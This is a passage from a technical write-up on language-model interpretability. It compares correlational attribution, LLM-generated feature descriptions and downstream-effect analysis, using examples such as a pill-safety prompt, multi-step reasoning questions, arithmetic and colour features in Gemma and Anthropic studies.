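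Correlations across texts can also be misleading about what a group of neurons does. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which an impatient user asks about five leftover pills and the model sometimes recommends taking them all. Across 150 variants of the prompt, they measured how strongly each group's attribution correlated with the rate of harmful answers. They then switched each group off, or doubled its activations, on the original prompt, which produced harmful answers 28% of the time without intervention.

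| Automatic label | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The correlations correctly predicted the effects of the top two groups. For "medication safety deflection", both the label and the correlation suggest that the group prevents harmful answers, but switching it off eliminated harmful answers. "Urgent medication reminders" had the same mismatch, and Arora and colleagues suspect that this group is responsible for following instructions in general. These correlations concern contributions to the output, but any score that rises and falls with a property across texts can be misleading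 in the same way.

### Descriptions without input attribution

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives the best evidence that activating excerpts sometimes make input attribution unnecessary. Its pipeline gives a language model five activating excerpts for each feature and the tokens the feature makes more or less likely. The language model writes a short description of each feature, then sorts the descriptions into groups relevant to the prompt. The pipeline uses no input attribution scores for either step, and it costs about five cents for a small graph.

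The researchers tested the pipeline on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas before naming Austin. It found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two others, such features existed but the pipeline missed them, and in one there were none. Doubling the activations of these groups made the correct answer more likely, and switching them off made it less likely, so the groups affected the answer as well as having plausible labels.

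The result suggests that not every description needs input attribution, but the pipeline did use an attribution graph to choose the few dozen features it described. The task also involved features that were easy to recognize from excerpts. A feature for Texas, for example, often fires on "Texas" itself, so five short excerpts are enough to identify it. They would be much less useful for a feature like 619, whose activating tokens look unrelated.

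The pipeline did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers in two parallel ways, by estimating the size of the result and by calculating its last digit exactly. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the pipeline's 1,885 groups had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most groups had names like "plus sign" or "digit tokens", so they revealed little about how the model adds. They were still coherent, and they scored well on the usual tests. Given a group's description and ten features, only one of which belonged to the group, a language model picked the right one 87% of the time.

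Input attribution may not have solved this. Scores for the tokens in "114+405=" might show which digits a feature uses, but the description would still have to cover what the feature does with them.

### Features that look alike but have different effects

Two features can respond to the same words and still do different things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on text about business competition but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". An adequate description of this feature needs both facts. For each of 100 features, they also compared a description based on activating texts with one based on the tokens the feature promotes. The two were similar for only 41 features.

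One study tested how well descriptions capture a feature's effect by artificially strengthening the feature and asking a language model to use the description to pick the resulting text from three candidates. For residual-stream features of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions from activating texts led to the right choice 49.2% of the time and descriptions from promoted tokens 56.5%, compared with 33% for guessing. Combining both sources worked better still and also improved predictions of what activates the feature.

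Even the tokens that features promote can fail to distinguish them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that fire on the same token in "What is the color of grass?". Both features have top excerpts about the colour green in computer code, and both promote words related to green. But suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other doesn't change the answer.

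The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each feature influences. The feature that changed the answer feeds features for naming colours. The other feeds features for writing colour codes such as "#6dbe5b", and suppressing it does change the answer to the question "What is the hex value of green?".

They tested the approach on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and a language model had to rank the candidates by how likely they were to be that one. The score is

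$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

so 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top excerpts | 0.457 |
| Top excerpts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top excerpts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The language model ranked the features hardly better than chance when given excerpts alone. Information about later features helped, but the model still often ranked the wrong feature first. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and they cover only ten groups. The researchers also chose features that look alike, so excerpts are probably a better guide to what an ordinary feature does.
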